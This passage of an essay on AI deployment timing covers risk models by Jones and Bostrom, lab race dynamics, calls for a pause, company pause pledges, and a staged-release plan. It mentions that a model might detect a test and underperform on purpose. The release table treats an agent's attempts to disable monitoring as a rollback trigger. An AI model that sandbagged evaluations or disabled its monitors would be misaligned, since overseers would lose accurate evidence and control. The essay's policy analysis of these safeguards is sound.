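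Jones also calculated the highest one-off risk worth accepting. In the case where the value of money falls faster, it is 4.9% for an AI that brings 10% growth and only 7.1% for one that brings unlimited wealth, because there is a limit to how happy even an infinite income can make a person. But if the AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 29%, because in this model longer lives directly offset the danger of death.

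The model offers a choice between using the AI and never using it, which makes refusal look worse than a delay would be. Jones accepts that it may be best to wait until nobody can reduce the risk any further. Houlden (2024) extended his work in *‘The AI Dilemma’* by adding the option to pause, and a 2025 correction revealed some worthwhile pauses that a coding error had hidden. Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is much worse than that, so they would accept less risk.

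Jones and Bostrom can both justify large risks mainly because they assume that AI will lengthen lives. Superintelligence may do that, but an agent that manages databases or buys aeroplane tickets doesn't. A company that wants to hurry because people are dying should be able to explain how releasing its product would save them.

### Racing through a minefield

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, calls the developer's dilemma the "deployment problem". A company on the verge of developing very powerful AI could cause a catastrophe by deploying it too soon, but if it waits, a less careful company may deploy first. He compares this to a race through a minefield in which a single mine could kill all the runners.

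Karnofsky thinks careful developers need to stay strong enough collectively to contain careless ones. They can share safety methods widely while guarding their models' weights, show others how dangerous a system is, and make deals to avoid a race. Once they can trust a system, they can deploy it for defence, for example to fix security holes before someone else's AI exploits them. He warns that the market won't produce this behaviour by itself, because a system can be safe enough to sell but not safe enough to trust with great power.

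Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies share a market worth $100 billion. If they move at the same speed, each gets $50 billion. If only one hurries, it gets $80 billion and the other gets $20 billion. Each company therefore earns $30 billion more by hurrying, whatever the other does. But if both hurry, they earn no more than if both had waited, and everybody faces a higher risk.

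If the companies' leaders think the extra risk outweighs $30 billion for them too, each would prefer to wait as long as it could be sure the other was waiting, so they would need a way to check. But fear of catastrophe may not be enough to make them wait. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) finds that people who care only about their own survival should accept bigger gambles than would be sensible for humanity as a whole. Binder adds that sharing safety techniques with such people may not always make the world safer, presumably because they might use the extra safety to launch earlier.

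One developer can still wait alone for about as long as its lead lasts. Bostrom calls this "burning" the lead and finds it relatively attractive, because it needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. With a three-month lead and the steady progress of the first example, the risk would fall from 5% to about 4.7%. If a catastrophe would destroy 500 years of benefits, that reduction would save an expected year and a half of benefits in exchange for a three-month delay. The gain would be larger if safety work speeds up once the system exists. But the leader may not know that it is ahead, and Bostrom estimates that any lead would be a small number of months.

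### Who wants to wait, and until when

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a Statement on Superintelligence, which more than 50,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, they want a ban on developing superintelligence that would last at least until scientists broadly agree it can be developed safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports it. Because the ban covers development, it would stop the work before there was anything to deploy. A poll could measure public support, but it is harder to say how many scientists would have to agree, particularly if those who know the system best work for the company building it.

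In June 2026, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated agreement to pause or slow frontier model development, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). The next month, employees of several leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,224 signatures within about a day and 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

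The letter's signers asked only that the US government support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they named no danger sign that should trigger a slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They want to be able to slow down later, with a neutral party checking that every company does.

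That modesty probably helped the letter attract so many senior people, but it also drew criticism. Nate Soares of MIRI called the letter "decent by the standards of 2024" and argued that authorities would immediately close a bridge if experts disagreed this much about whether it would collapse. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, which quotes Soares, defends the careful wording as necessary for agreement. It also quotes signers, including OpenAI's Dean Ball, who thinks a deal could start with just the United States and China, and his colleague Geoff Penington, who warns that a coordinated slowdown might conflict with antitrust law. Governments could remove that obstacle by permitting agreements that cover only safety.

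In September, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws went further than the letter. In a statement on the New York State Assembly website (2026), they called on the companies themselves to pace development together, which they thought was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argues that the real danger is concentrating AI in a few companies, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* (2026). A pause designed by today's leaders could indeed protect them from newcomers. But if no company can control a system, spreading AI among more companies does not make it controllable. Meta's own chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the employees' letter.

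Other opponents fear that a pause would give China the lead. Bostrom lists more ways a pause could backfire. It might come too early, seem pointless and make people unwilling to pause again when it mattered. An exemption for national security could move the work into secret military projects. Chips and methods might keep improving during the pause, so that AI leapt ahead when the pause ended. These are good objections to a long, badly enforced ban on development, but they have much less force against a three-month delay before a finished system's release.

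### What the companies have promised

The top risk level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rulebook for dangerous abilities, is "critical". Nolan reports that the company had pledged to pause development at that level until it could build better controls. On 7 August 2026, two and a half weeks after disclosing the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released.

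OpenAI did slow down. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported the pause on 18 August, along with Pachocki's call for tools to coordinate pacing across companies and countries. OpenAI said it had stopped one kind of training on the latest models it meant to deploy and had moved staff to security and alignment. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until it had more evidence of alignment. But by 11 September it had released GPT-6 Astra.

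The pledge seems to have had some effect, but OpenAI decided for itself when its controls were good enough. It was also rewriting the framework at the time, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). New evidence can justify changing a rule, but a promise offers less assurance if the company that made it can revise it when it becomes inconvenient.

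The pause didn't obviously drive away OpenAI's customers. In September the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because Astra's users were straining its computers (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). But the pause lasted only two weeks, and Nick Moës, who heads the nonprofit The Future Society, warned that OpenAI might be "replaced by Anthropic" if it kept slowing down while its rivals did not (eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed a voluntary joint pause with his staff that month. He also said publicly that shifting focus to safety would have a cost but would be worth it (Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*, 2026).

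In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, reasoning that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development. That is consistent with its call in June for a coordinated pause, but it means Anthropic will wait only if others do.

Anthropic's reasoning is sound for a pause of several years, which would probably leave the field to other developers, but it is weaker for a pause no longer than the company's lead. Anthropic also helps set the pace that it says it can't resist alone. It could promise to wait three months if a specified danger sign appeared, and longer if specified competitors made the same promise. That would limit its potential losses and give those competitors a reason to join.

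### What a pacing agreement would measure

Companies that agree to slow down need something to measure, and training computation is an obvious candidate because large data centres are hard to hide. But a fixed cap would become less restrictive as training methods improved. If methods became three times as efficient every year, then after two years a training run under the same cap would achieve what had once taken nine times the computation. The parties could lower the cap regularly or measure models' abilities directly. With direct measurement, though, a company might choose favourable tests, and a model that detected a test might deliberately underperform.

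A complete stop is easier to check than a slowdown, because inspectors can recognise an idle data centre more easily than one working at half its usual pace. Bostrom suggests that the United States and China could suspend large training runs for a limited time and let inspectors confirm that their biggest AI centres were idle. But researchers could keep improving their methods on smaller computers, and the centres would have to either stop serving customers or show inspectors what they were running.

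### Release in stages

A developer can also avoid choosing between a full release and a long wait. It can release a system in stages and set a condition for each one, so that most of the benefits arrive early while the riskiest uses wait for evidence. For an agent that manages computer networks, the conditions might be:

| Stage | Condition for starting it | Who decides | What sends it back |
|---|---|---|---|
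| Use by the developer's staff | Monitors catch deliberate violations that testers have planted | A safety team that doesn't need the agent's work | Any attempt to disable monitoring |
| 1,000 outside customers | Three months of internal use without a serious unexplained failure | The safety team and an outside evaluator, who must both agree | One failure that a customer can't reverse |
| General release | Customers have practised shutting the agent down and restoring their data | The same two, using reports that come directly from customers | More failures than the developer predicted |
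| Control of a power grid | Strong evidence that the agent can't cause a lasting blackout | The grid's safety regulator | Any loss of manual control |
| Publication of the weights | Evidence that the model would be safe even if users removed its safeguards | A public authority with no stake in the developer | Nothing can |

Every possible judge has a weakness. A developer's own staff know the system best, but their employer earns more if they approve it. Outside evaluators have less reason to approve it, but they depend on the developer for information, as METR found when Anthropic ended its check on how computing was divided. A regulator can demand information and enforce a refusal, but it may lack expertise and take months. It therefore makes sense to require two approvals to proceed but only one objection to stop.

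The default while people are still arguing also matters. OpenAI now expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A release plan could likewise keep the system at its current stage until the evidence for the next one is complete. This would give the developer a reason to produce that evidence quickly.

A fairly dangerous system could still pass the tests. In one version of Bostrom's model, a system's chance of failing each test equals its chance of causing a catastrophe. A system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe would pass three tests in a row about half the time, while one with an 80% chance would do so less than 1% of the time. Bostrom adds that testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to change their decision based on the results.

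Competitors could make waiting easier by agreeing to pause together. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that they do this when tests find dangerous abilities in one company's model, so that a company would not fall behind for reporting a bad result. It cites a survey in which 93% of 51 experts thought a developer should pause if it found "sufficiently dangerous" abilities. The companies would still have to agree on which abilities are sufficiently dangerous, preferably before any of them had a model that might qualify.
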